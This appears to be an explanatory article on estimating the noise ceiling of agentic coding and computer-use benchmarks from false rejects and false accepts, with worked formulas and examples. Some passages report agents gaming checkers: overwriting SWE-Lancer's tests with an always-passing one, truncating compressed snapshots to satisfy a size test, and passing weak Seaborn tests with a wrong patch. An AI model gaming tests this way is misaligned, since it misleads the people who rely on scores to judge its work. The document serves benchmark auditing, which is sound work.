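# Estimating the noise ceiling of agentic benchmarks from task and label errors

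## What a noise ceiling is and how agent benchmarks are scored

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks an AI agent carries out over many steps in a software environment, such as a code repository, a command line or a desktop. When the agent stops, an automatic checker marks the run as a pass or a fail. The checker may be a suite of tests, a comparison of database states or another model acting as judge. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. The noise ceiling of a benchmark is roughly the expected score of a faultless agent. It is below 100% when some tasks are ambiguous, impossible as written or wrongly marked.

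An agent that scores 80% has failed one task in five, but the score alone doesn't show whether the agent or the benchmark caused those failures. This question became practical for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures come from the models' limits or the dataset's properties. If the ceiling was near 100%, models could still gain about 19 points, but if it was 82%, they could gain only about one, and a later score of 90% would need some explanation other than skill.

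### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, whose tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user of an open-source library reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue". A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed code change that often includes new tests, and the maintainers merge the change. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned such issues and their merged pull requests into tasks.

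One of them, astropy-14365, concerns how Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, reads data tables in a text format called QDP. According to the issue, Astropy recognizes QDP commands only in capitals, although the QDP program itself ignores case and people often write these files by hand. The issue includes a two-line file that begins "read serr 1 2", the error Astropy raises on it, and the expected result, which is that the file loads as a table. The agent gets this text and a copy of the repository from before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. It submits a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add.

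To grade the answer, the checker installs the old repository, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix; astropy-14365 has one. Pass-to-pass tests, of which it has eight, pass on the old code and must still pass after the agent's patch, so an agent gets no credit for a fix that breaks something else. The agent passes only if every test of both types passes, and a test with no recorded result counts as failed.

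The benchmark also stores the developer's own fix as the reference solution, called the "gold patch" in coding benchmarks. Here it changes two lines of code. One change makes the pattern that sorts lines into types ignore case, and the other lets "no" as well as "NO" stand for a missing value.

When Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, it changed the pattern for commands from upper case to lower case. The patch would have broken upper-case files that had worked before, and it failed existing tests as well as the new one. This failure was clearly the model's fault. But a programmer who made only the first of the two changes in the reference solution would fix the reported error and could still fail. The issue asks about commands and never mentions missing values, though it does say that QDP is not case sensitive. The programmer's patch would fail if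 the hidden test contained a lower-case "no", and the programmer has no way to find out whether it does.

Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that makes such cases likely. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that touched the test files. They then ran each candidate's tests with and without the developer's fix and required at least one test to go from fail to pass. They also dropped tasks whose tests failed because they used names that did not yet exist in the code. This left 2,294 tasks, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The procedure guarantees that the reference solution passes, but not that other correct solutions will, since the developers presumably wrote their tests to protect their own code rather than to grade other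 solutions.

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how far models could act on their own, and it suspected that flawed tasks were lowering the scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. They looked for vague issue texts and for tests that would reject valid solutions, and graded the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the most severe of the three grades and removed any task with a 2 or a 3, along with any task where a reviewer reported another major flaw. The rule was deliberately strict, so one reviewer could eliminate a sound task, and it removed 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder, with as many of the longer tasks as possible.

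GPT-4o's best score with open-source agent software was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one. A shift toward easier tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This fits OpenAI's view that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures.

SWE-bench Pro handles vague tasks differently, by giving the agent more information. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public, and leaves out fixes of ten lines or fewer. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had people rewrite the problem statements and add requirements based on the tests. The task description also names any new function or class that the tests call by name. Deng and colleagues ran the tests on the reference solutions several times to remove tasks with unstable results, and had reviewers remove tests that were irrelevant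 or too broad. An agent should therefore lose fewer points over details it could not have known. But the benchmark no longer measures how well an agent works out what a vague request means, which is a good part of a programmer's job.

### How other benchmarks check a run

Terminal-Bench sets tasks on the command line. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) introduced version 2.0 in *Terminal-Bench*. It has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, human-written reference solution and set of tests. Scoring is all or nothing, as in SWE-bench. A single failed test fails the task, according to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the documentation for one implementation of the benchmark.

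*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks on a desktop computer simulated in a virtual machine, with programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. Each task has its own script, which fetches files or settings from the machine afterwards and checks them, for instance to see whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. The scripts can award partial credit, and on impossible tasks the agent scores by declaring failure.

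In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent passes, scoring 1, if the final database is identical to the one correct end state and the agent's messages contain certain required strings, such as the amount of a refund. Otherwise it scores 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could return an item without asking the customer to confirm, against the shop's policy, and still pass.

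### Defining the ceiling

These checkers can make two kinds of error. A false reject is a valid solution that the checker fails, and a false accept is an invalid or incomplete solution that it passes, like the unconfirmed return in τ-bench. The noise ceiling is the expected score of an ideal agent, one that solves every task as stated and has no knowledge of the hidden tests or answers. False rejects lower the ceiling. False accepts don't change it, because the ideal agent submits valid solutions anyway, but they inflate the scores of real agents. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which ten reject every valid solution and another ten pass any attempt. The ideal agent scores 90%, and an agent that can't solve any of the tasks still scores 10%.

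The definition includes the word "expected" because many tasks are flawed but not impossible. If an issue's text allows several designs but the tests accept only some of them, the ideal agent will pass on some attempts and fail on others, so the task adds only a fraction of its full score to the ceiling.

The noise ceiling is not simply 100% minus the share of flawed tasks, because some flawed tasks produce only false accepts, which don't lower the ideal agent's score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) defines a benchmark's error rate as the percentage of tasks that are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. The flaw rate is broader and includes every task whose instructions, environment or checker make the result an unreliable sign of whether the agent did the job.

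The human score isn't a ceiling either. People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, but people can fail a task because they misread the instructions or struggle with unfamiliar software, so an agent that scores higher may simply be better at the tasks.

### Where the idea comes from

In neuroscience, a noise ceiling is a limit on how well any model can predict brain measurements. When a person sees the same picture twice, the recorded activity differs, partly because the scanner is noisy and partly because the brain's state changes. A model given only the picture cannot predict that difference. If S is the variance in the recordings that the pictures cause and E is the variance that remains when the picture stays the same, the best possible model explains a share S/(S+E) of the total variance. If S is 3 and E is 1, that share is 75%. A model that explains 70% is then close to the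 ceiling, even though 70% may look low. Averaging four recordings of each picture cuts E to a quarter and raises the ceiling to about 92%.

The noise ceiling is closely related to the Bayes error in statistics, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given kind of input. Suppose that 90% of patients with a certain set of test results have a disease. The best rule is to diagnose all of them with it, which will be wrong for 10% of them, and no classifier can do better from the same test results. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs, 1 − E[max P(y|x)], where x is the input, y is the answer, and the maximum is over the possible answers.

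An agentic benchmark resembles both cases but differs in some important ways. A neuroscientist can estimate E by showing the picture again. Each task in an agentic benchmark usually has one fixed checker, and if it wrongly rejects a patch once, it will normally do so every time. Rerunning the checker does not expose the mistake, so someone has to inspect the task or find indirect evidence.

The standard is also hidden from the agent. In terms of the Bayes error, the issue text is the input and whatever the tests accept is the answer, but the text does not always determine the answer. A classifier that reaches the Bayes limit uses every regularity in the data, and an agent could similarly learn the habits of a project's maintainers and guess which design their tests will accept. The noise ceiling as defined above assumes that agents cannot do this, so an agent that guesses well can score somewhat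 above it without having seen the answers.

Random noise in brain recordings lowers the expected score of every model that predicts from the picture, but a flawed checker can either lower or raise a score. Both can happen in the same benchmark, so a plausible total score may include many mistakes that cancel out.

### Task errors, sampling error and run-to-run variation

Errors in a benchmark's tasks are distinct from two other sources of uncertainty in its scores, though people often call a benchmark "noisy" without separating them. One is sampling error, which arises because the benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of similar tasks would have given a different score. The other is variation between runs of the same agent. A language model's output is partly random, so the agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on another.

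A little algebra shows how they differ. Let p be the agent's chance of passing a particular task in one run. If the benchmark has n independently drawn tasks and the agent attempts each of them m times, the variance of its average score is

(V + W/m) / n

where V is the variance of p across tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p). Further runs shrink only the second term, while further tasks shrink both. Neither does anything about task errors, because these are already inside p. If a task rejects every valid solution, the ideal agent has p = 0 on it after one run or a thousand.

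With one run per task, the formula reduces to s(1 − s)/n, where s is the expected score. Inspect Evals reports a score of 31.5% for GPT-5 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Even on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of a point or two between a score and an estimated ceiling could be due to chance.

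Variation between runs can be large. Yao and colleagues measure it with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, with a 61% chance of success each time, it would have passed all eight attempts only about 2% of the time. The tasks must therefore have differed a great deal, with some that GPT-4o almost always passed and others that it seldom passed. A task deserves a closer look if an agent fails it in every one of many attempts, but a single failed run is weak evidence of anything. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently for expert review.

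These kinds of noise overlap somewhat, because some checkers vary as well. Many Terminal-Bench test scripts download software before they run, and Inspect Evals found that network errors sometimes made the marking fail, so its version retries up to three times. An earlier edition of the benchmark had a task that involved downloading from YouTube. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that YouTube kept changing its bot defenses, so a solution might work one day and not the next. Such failures lower the ceiling for every agent, even though they look like variation in the agent being tested.

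They also mean that the ceiling can depend on who runs the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones Epoch AI could validate on its own machines. XLANG's *OSWorld* allows evaluators to leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, so one OSWorld score may cover 369 tasks and another 361. Two scores on the same benchmark can thus have slightly different ceilings even before accounting for faulty tests.

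## How tasks and checkers go wrong

An agent's score is good evidence of its skill only if two conditions hold. An agent must be able to solve the tasks if and only if it has the skill in question, and the checker must pass a run if and only if the agent has solved the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call these conditions task validity and outcome validity. They built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist around the two conditions. It lists questions for people who make or use benchmarks, such as whether an agent could guess the answer or whether data from an earlier task remains in the environment.

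Task validity fails when a task is impossible even for a skilled agent, or when a shortcut lets an unskilled agent pass. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had such a shortcut. It stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could access, and the password didn't stop the agent from replacing the files inside. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

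They also tested an agent that returns only empty responses on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never answers also leaves it unchanged, so the checker passes both unless the task also requires particular text in the reply. The empty-response agent also passed 6% of the retail tasks.

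These are false accepts, which do not change the ceiling, but they mean that an agent with no skill could score 38% on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure of task validity, because the agent needs no knowledge of the airline's rules, but their detailed results list it under outcome validity, because the correct end state is too simple. Both descriptions seem fair. Sometimes an error can be blamed on either the task or the checker, but it is usually clear whether the error is a false accept or a false reject, and only that distinction affects the ceiling.

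### Overly strict tests

An overly strict test requires one way of doing something that the task leaves open. A clear example is pylint-4551, from SWE-bench Verified. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, the annotations that show what type of value a variable should hold. The user gave an example of a small class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, and asked for "something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

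Pylint's developers solved this with a new function, `get_annotation`, in pyreverse's utilities file. Their tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A programmer has no particular reason to create it, since the same logic could go into an existing function or a new one with any other name.

Suppose an agent does that, and pyreverse now shows the types correctly. When the checker loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests. Because the checker counts a test with no result as failed, the agent fails all of them, including any unrelated to type hints. To pass, it would have to pick the right name, put the function in the right file and make it behave as the tests expect. OpenAI notes that some models might guess the name, but many valid solutions will fail. The error is a false reject.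 The task got through both the original filter for such names and the human review for SWE-bench Verified.

People who write tasks from scratch make the same mistake. Drawing on experience as a Terminal-Bench reviewer, Bercovich (2026) describes a Linux file-permissions task in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. One group of tests checked whether the right people could perform the right operations. Another checked the permission settings themselves, although different settings might have achieved the same result. Bercovich also objects to tests that check whether a particular software library is installed when the task instructions don't require it.

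### Tests of unstated requirements

In sympy-18199, also from SWE-bench Verified, the tests require extra work rather than a particular name. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a, as in the example a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. To fix this, the function only needs to check whether p divides a and, if it does, include 0.

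The pull request behind the task did more than fix the missing zero. It closed three issues, but the task description contains the text of only one. According to the developers' notes, `nthroot_mod` now also supports composite moduli, so p no longer has to be prime. Adding that support takes much more work. With a prime modulus, x² = 1 has at most two solutions, but modulo 15 it has four (1, 4, 11 and 14). One way to find them is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combine the answers. An agent that has read only about the missing zero, with an example in which p is prime, has no reason to add support for composite moduli.

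The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two, so this is again a false reject. OpenAI originally called such tests "wide", unlike the "narrow" tests of pylint-4551. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, uses the name "underspecified prompts" instead. Either name fits, because the tests don't match the description, and one could fix that by deleting the tests for the other two issues or by adding those issues to the description.

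Sometimes the information exists but the agent can't access it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a task about error messages in Django, a framework for building websites. The task description links to three pieces of relevant code and documentation, but the agent has no internet access. Other tasks omit only a small detail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recounts that the developers of Agentless, a bug-fixing system, inspected a subset of SWE-bench and found issues that lacked a required name or an exact string.

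### Misleading prompts and wrong reference answers

A prompt can also contradict its tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* and OpenAI's own audit both describe a SWE-bench Pro task, taken from the OpenLibrary project, in which the agent has to turn the entries of a book's table of contents into text. The prompt specifies the format down to single spaces. A line in its example begins with one space and a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two spaces.

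A misleading prompt can cause both false rejects and false accepts. Here, an agent that follows the prompt fails, while one that ignores it and prints two spaces passes without having done the task as stated. The requirements that SWE-bench Pro adds to its prompts can make this more likely, since a longer prompt has more places to contradict the tests. Bercovich prefers short instructions partly for this reason.

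Wrong reference answers do the same kind of damage, but the error starts in the developers' code. Another SWE-bench Pro task, flipt-cd2f3b0, comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its rules can include the condition "is not one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the condition should be true, but the test expects false. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that relies on Claude's analysis of the tests, explains that Flipt's developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The benchmark took the code and tests from before they corrected the mistake.

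When the reference solution and the tests contain the same mistake, a filter that runs the tests on the reference solution can't catch it, because the solution passes. The tests then fail correct solutions and pass solutions with the original bug.

A reference answer may also be just one of several correct answers. BIRD is a benchmark in which agents write database queries, and the checker compares the results with those of a reference query. Zhu and colleagues discuss a task that asks for the name, area and year of independence of the country with the smallest population. One query returns every country tied for smallest, and another returns just one of them. Both queries answer the question, but if there is a tie, the checker will reject one of them. This is in effect an overly strict test, and it produces only false rejects.

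### Low-coverage tests

Low-coverage tests produce false accepts because they check too little. Zhu and colleagues give an example from Seaborn, a Python charting library. Its curve-fitting function failed when some x or y values were missing. The test for the fix removes the x and y values from the same five rows and checks that the function still works.

One AI agent submitted a patch that drops the missing x values and the missing y values separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The lists have the same length in the test, so the patch passes. But if one row has an x and no y, the function stops with an error. Worse, if one row lacks an x and another lacks a y, the lists have the same length and the patch will match some x values with the wrong y values. A correct fix would drop every row that is missing either value.

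Such gaps can come from how developers maintain tests. In NodeBB-a91721, a SWE-bench Pro task about forum software, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that both tests still supply an email address. It speculates that the developers adjusted existing tests to fit the changed code without writing new ones, an omission the benchmark's collection process would not have caught.

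An agent can also exploit the gap between what a task asks for and what its tests check. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the tasks themselves. The agent had to produce compressed snapshots of a program's state, and the tests checked that a snapshot was smaller than another file but not that it could be decompressed. One model passed by cutting off the end of the data until it was small enough, which made the snapshot useless.

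Repairs meant to stop a test from rejecting correct solutions can let wrong ones pass. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had a model loosen tests that seemed too strict. In one Pylint task, the loosened test accepted any absolute file path that contained the word "pylint". Correct fixes now passed, but so would a wrong path such as /tmp/pylint. Adding requirements to the prompt creates a similar problem. According to the LessWrong post, the requirements in SWE-bench Pro often include details that no test checks, so an agent can ignore them and still pass.

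### Checkers for computer use

Desktop and browser tasks can often be completed in more than one way, and whoever wrote the checker may not have thought of them all. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and some on which they agreed.

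In eight of the 57 OSWorld runs, the agent reached the goal by a valid path that the checker missed. Dong and colleagues don't describe the eight runs individually, but this could happen if, for example, the task is to give a text editor a dark theme and the checker reads only one line of the editor's settings file. An agent that makes the editor dark through a different setting would complete the task but be marked as failing.

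Answers in words cause similar errors. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of popular kinds of website, one task asked which of the top ten posts in a forum about books recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the string-matching checker rejected its answer. Dong and colleagues found no such errors in 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in business software. The sample is small, but a checker plausibly makes fewer errors when the task itself is to create a particular record.

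Replacing string comparison with a judge model may reduce false rejects, but the judge can also make mistakes. Another WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report that the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which totals 53. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their study can't show how often these benchmarks accept wrong answers.

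### Changing environments and tight limits

Some tasks are sound at release but break later. Many of OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites, and the checkers find the relevant part of a page by its position or by labels in its code. A redesign makes the checker look in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to layouts, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section.

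A website can also block the agent. In one task from AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions about the live web, the agent had to find a place to eat. It got an error from DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. The checker had no valid solution to reject, but the effect on the score is the same as that of a false reject, so it makes sense to count such tasks with the false rejects.

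An environment can also be wrong from the start. One OSWorld task asks for the battery level, but the virtual machine has no battery information, so every honest attempt fails. OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version, regardless of what the agent did.

Time and resource limits cause false rejects when a valid solution cannot fit within them. Bercovich wrote a task for Terminal-Bench in which the agent installs Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the agent first has to build a special installation disk. Bercovich set a two-hour limit, which was enough, but even a perfect agent would have failed with a half-hour limit. The task was not included in the official benchmark because it took too long to run.

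If the prompt says that a program must finish within a second, a slower program is wrong. But a time limit is a flaw when it is not part of the task, or when the result depends on the machine. Bercovich warns that if resources are deliberately tight, a task that passes on one system may fail on an almost identical one. SWE-Lancer's tests have fixed time limits, so a slow computer could make a correct program fail. Limits on the number of requests can cause the same problem. For example, WebArena's copy of Reddit may stop responding to an agent that makes too many requests.

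### Why pull requests make unreliable tasks

Most of the coding examples above come from pull requests, and there is a reason for that. Yao, Wang and colleagues describe a task with three sets of behaviors. In simplified notation, P is everything the prompt requires, T is everything the tests check and G is everything the reference solution does. In a well-formed task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

The tests should check only what the prompt requires. Call what the tests check T and what the prompt requires P. The reference solution does everything in P but also makes some choices that the prompt leaves open. If T includes any of those choices, the checker can reject a valid solution. If T omits something in P, the checker can accept an invalid one. Avoiding both errors requires T and P to be the same.

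The developers who wrote the tests had G in front of them and only needed to check their own change, so they could reasonably call `get_annotation` by name. A pull request may also fix several problems at once, as in sympy-18199. An issue often starts a long discussion, and OpenAI points out that maintainers and contributors settle a lot there, so the original description, the final code and the tests don't always match.

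Running the tests on the reference solution confirms only that T lies inside G. To confirm that T lies inside P, someone has to read the prompt and decide what it requires. Aggarwal and Hu similarly note that a wrong patch that passes proves that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails proves nothing about the test until someone has judged whether the patch was correct.

Writing tasks from scratch removes some of these causes, because the author can decide on the requirements first and then test exactly those. Such tasks can still be faulty, as the file-permissions task and the truncated snapshots show. Bercovich points out that authors who know the answer in advance can overlook other reasonable solutions. For example, someone who plants spelling errors in a set of invoices may supply a reference solution that catches exactly those errors, without noticing that an agent could clean the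 data just as sensibly and miss some of them.

### Why ambiguity is a matter of degree

Almost every request leaves something open, but this is usually harmless because programmers fill the gaps from the surrounding code. If every other function in a file raises a certain type of error for bad input, a new function should probably do so too, and a test that expects that error is fair even if the issue doesn't mention it. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its AI investigators access to each repository so they could separate ordinary ambiguity from requirements that nobody could have inferred.

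Aggarwal and Hu put the question in a useful way. Imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the task but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every reasonable fix they might write pass the tests? They grade the answer from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Behavior that the task describes almost word for word |
| 2 | Details that a careful reader would infer |
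| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as the exact wording of an error message |
| 4 | How the programmer wrote the fix, such as a private function or a new name that the task never mentions |

Pylint-4551 fits the description of a 4. In the Astropy task, a hidden test with a lower-case "no" would probably be a 2, because the issue says the file format ignores case.

Tests can also conflict with the conventions of the surrounding code. In django-16667, a form for choosing dates crashes if someone submits an enormous number for the year, month or day. The only change requested in the issue is that the form stop crashing. The tests require it to return the text "0-0-0", but the existing code returns whatever the user submitted for other invalid dates. A programmer who follows the project's practice will therefore fail. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges see the task description and the tests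 but not the repository, so they can miss conventions that would settle a question either way.

An overly strict test can still reject very few solutions, so it also matters how many programmers would make a different choice. In the main evaluation of their method, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered sound. The tests in these tasks did require details that the descriptions left open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message, yet nearly all the leading agents passed. The expected choice may have been the natural one, or some of the models may have seen the original fix.

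The same uncertainty affects false accepts. One DeepSWE task asks for an option that writes output to a file, which the user enters as a format, a colon and a file name. The reference solution handles file names that contain a colon, but the prompt doesn't mention them, no test checks them, and many agents' patches fail on them. Yao, Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the prompt and don't count the patches as wrong. A stricter auditor could call them false accepts, and would then report a higher error rate from the same runs.

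## How error rates set a ceiling

The noise ceiling depends on how often the checker rejects valid solutions and accepts invalid ones. For task i, let αᵢ be the chance that the checker passes a valid solution and βᵢ the chance that it passes an invalid one. False rejects push αᵢ below 1, and false accepts push βᵢ above 0. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro, defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, so αᵢ = 1 and βᵢ = 0.

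Let aᵢ be the agent's chance of producing a valid solution. The agent can pass by solving the task and having the checker agree, or by getting it wrong and having the checker miss the mistake. If it solves a task 80% of the time, and the checker passes half of valid solutions and a tenth of invalid ones, its chance of passing is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. The expected score on a benchmark of n tasks is the average of these chances:

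E[S] = (1/n) Σ [aᵢαᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)βᵢ]

The ideal agent has aᵢ = 1 on every task, so the second term disappears and the ceiling C is the average of the αᵢ:

C = (1/n) Σ αᵢ

Epidemiologists have long used the same identity to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the paper's example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A system that is right 75% of the time then scores 75%. The judge overstates the accuracy of weaker systems and understates that of stronger ones, and a perfect system scores only 90%.

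Real judges can be worse. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge other models' answers to MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The judge accepted 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the incorrect ones. A benchmark that used this judge would have a ceiling of about 84%, and a system that was always wrong would still score about 40%.

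Measuring αᵢ and βᵢ directly requires solutions already known to be valid or invalid. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write checkers, uses such solutions for 222 tasks. For each task, it computes the share of valid solutions that the checker passes, which estimates αᵢ, and the share of invalid solutions that the checker fails, which estimates 1 − βᵢ.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, comes close to measuring the ceiling directly. Graded against the benchmark's rubrics, or lists of criteria, the task authors' own materials scored 96.2% on average. Some of the missing 3.8 points may reflect real gaps in those materials. But the authors knew what they meant by each task, so equally good work by an outsider might score lower. The same test would be useless for SWE-bench, which kept only tasks whose reference solution passes. Measuring its ceiling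 this way would require valid solutions from programmers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

### Hard and soft ceilings

Suppose a share q of the tasks always reject valid work and the rest always accept it. The ceiling is then 1 − q. This is a hard ceiling, because an agent that submits only valid solutions can never beat it. If valid work on the flawed tasks still passes with an average chance ρ, the ideal agent earns 1 − q from the sound tasks and qρ from the flawed ones, so

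C = 1 − q(1 − ρ)

This is a soft ceiling because it is an average, so a lucky run can exceed it. In both formulas, the flaw rate q counts only flaws that can cause false rejects.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 200 tasks. Twenty have a hidden requirement that nobody could guess, such as a function name that the description never mentions, so ρ = 0. Ten have two equally good readings, and the tests accept only one of them, so ρ = 0.5. The tests for the other 170 accept every valid solution. The ideal agent passes all 170, none of the 20 and, on average, five of the ten. That makes 175 tasks, so the ceiling is 87.5%. The formula gives the same result with q = 15% and an average ρ of 5/30.

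The 20 impossible tasks alone would set a hard ceiling of 90%, and the 10 ambiguous tasks lower the average by another 2.5 points, to 87.5%. Subtracting the whole flaw rate from 100% would give 85%, which is too low.

Experiments that remove information from tasks show how much ρ can vary. *LHAW* (2026) reports results for 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use external software tools. Five models had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. The models had solved 83% to 100% of the original tasks, depending on the model and the group of tasks. They solved 8% to 14% of the altered tasks when the missing detail was critical to the outcome, 53% to 77% when its absence allowed divergent results, and 90% to 100% when its absence was benign. If all the tasks in the middle group were equally hard, the models would have had about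 a 22% to 39% chance of solving one on each attempt.

Unstated rules can be nearly as bad as unguessable names. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the constraints in 48 tasks vague or left them out, but still checked whether agents obeyed them. The share of runs in which agents finished the work fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while the share that obeyed the constraints fell by 73. Agents therefore obeyed the vague or missing constraints in at most 27% of runs.

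Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, instead clarified OSWorld's instructions by stating what each checker tests. The score of an agent based on GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.1%. These gains are not estimates of how far ambiguity lowers OSWorld's ceiling, because clearer instructions may also make a task easier, which raises aᵢ, and they don't help an agent that would have failed the task anyway.

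A checker can also create a soft ceiling even when the task is unambiguous. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks that required a whole test file to pass, because a single unreliable test in the file could fail a correct patch. If such a test fails at random one time in five, αᵢ is 0.8.

### How false accepts affect the score

Now suppose that 40 of the 170 sound tasks in the invented benchmark have weak tests that pass half of all invalid solutions. These tasks are flawed in the broad sense, but their tests never reject valid solutions, so they don't count toward q. Averaged over all 200 tasks, β is 10%. If an agent has the same true success rate a on every task, its expected score is 0.875a + 0.1(1 − a).

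| True success rate | Expected score without weak tests | Expected score with weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 60% | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The weak tests add ten points to the score of an agent that solves no tasks, four points to the score of one that solves 60%, and nothing to the score of one that solves them all. The benchmark overstates the success rate of agents that solve less than about 44% of the tasks and understates it for agents that solve more.

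A checker's overall accuracy doesn't determine the ceiling. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that two automatic checkers can score about equally well on a combined measure of accuracy but make different kinds of errors. Suppose one rejects 10% of valid solutions, the other accepts 10% of invalid ones, and neither makes any other mistakes. The ceiling is then 90% with the first checker and 100% with the second.

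The average βᵢ is a floor, the expected score of an agent that never solves a task. This floor depends on how the agent fails. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that does nothing.

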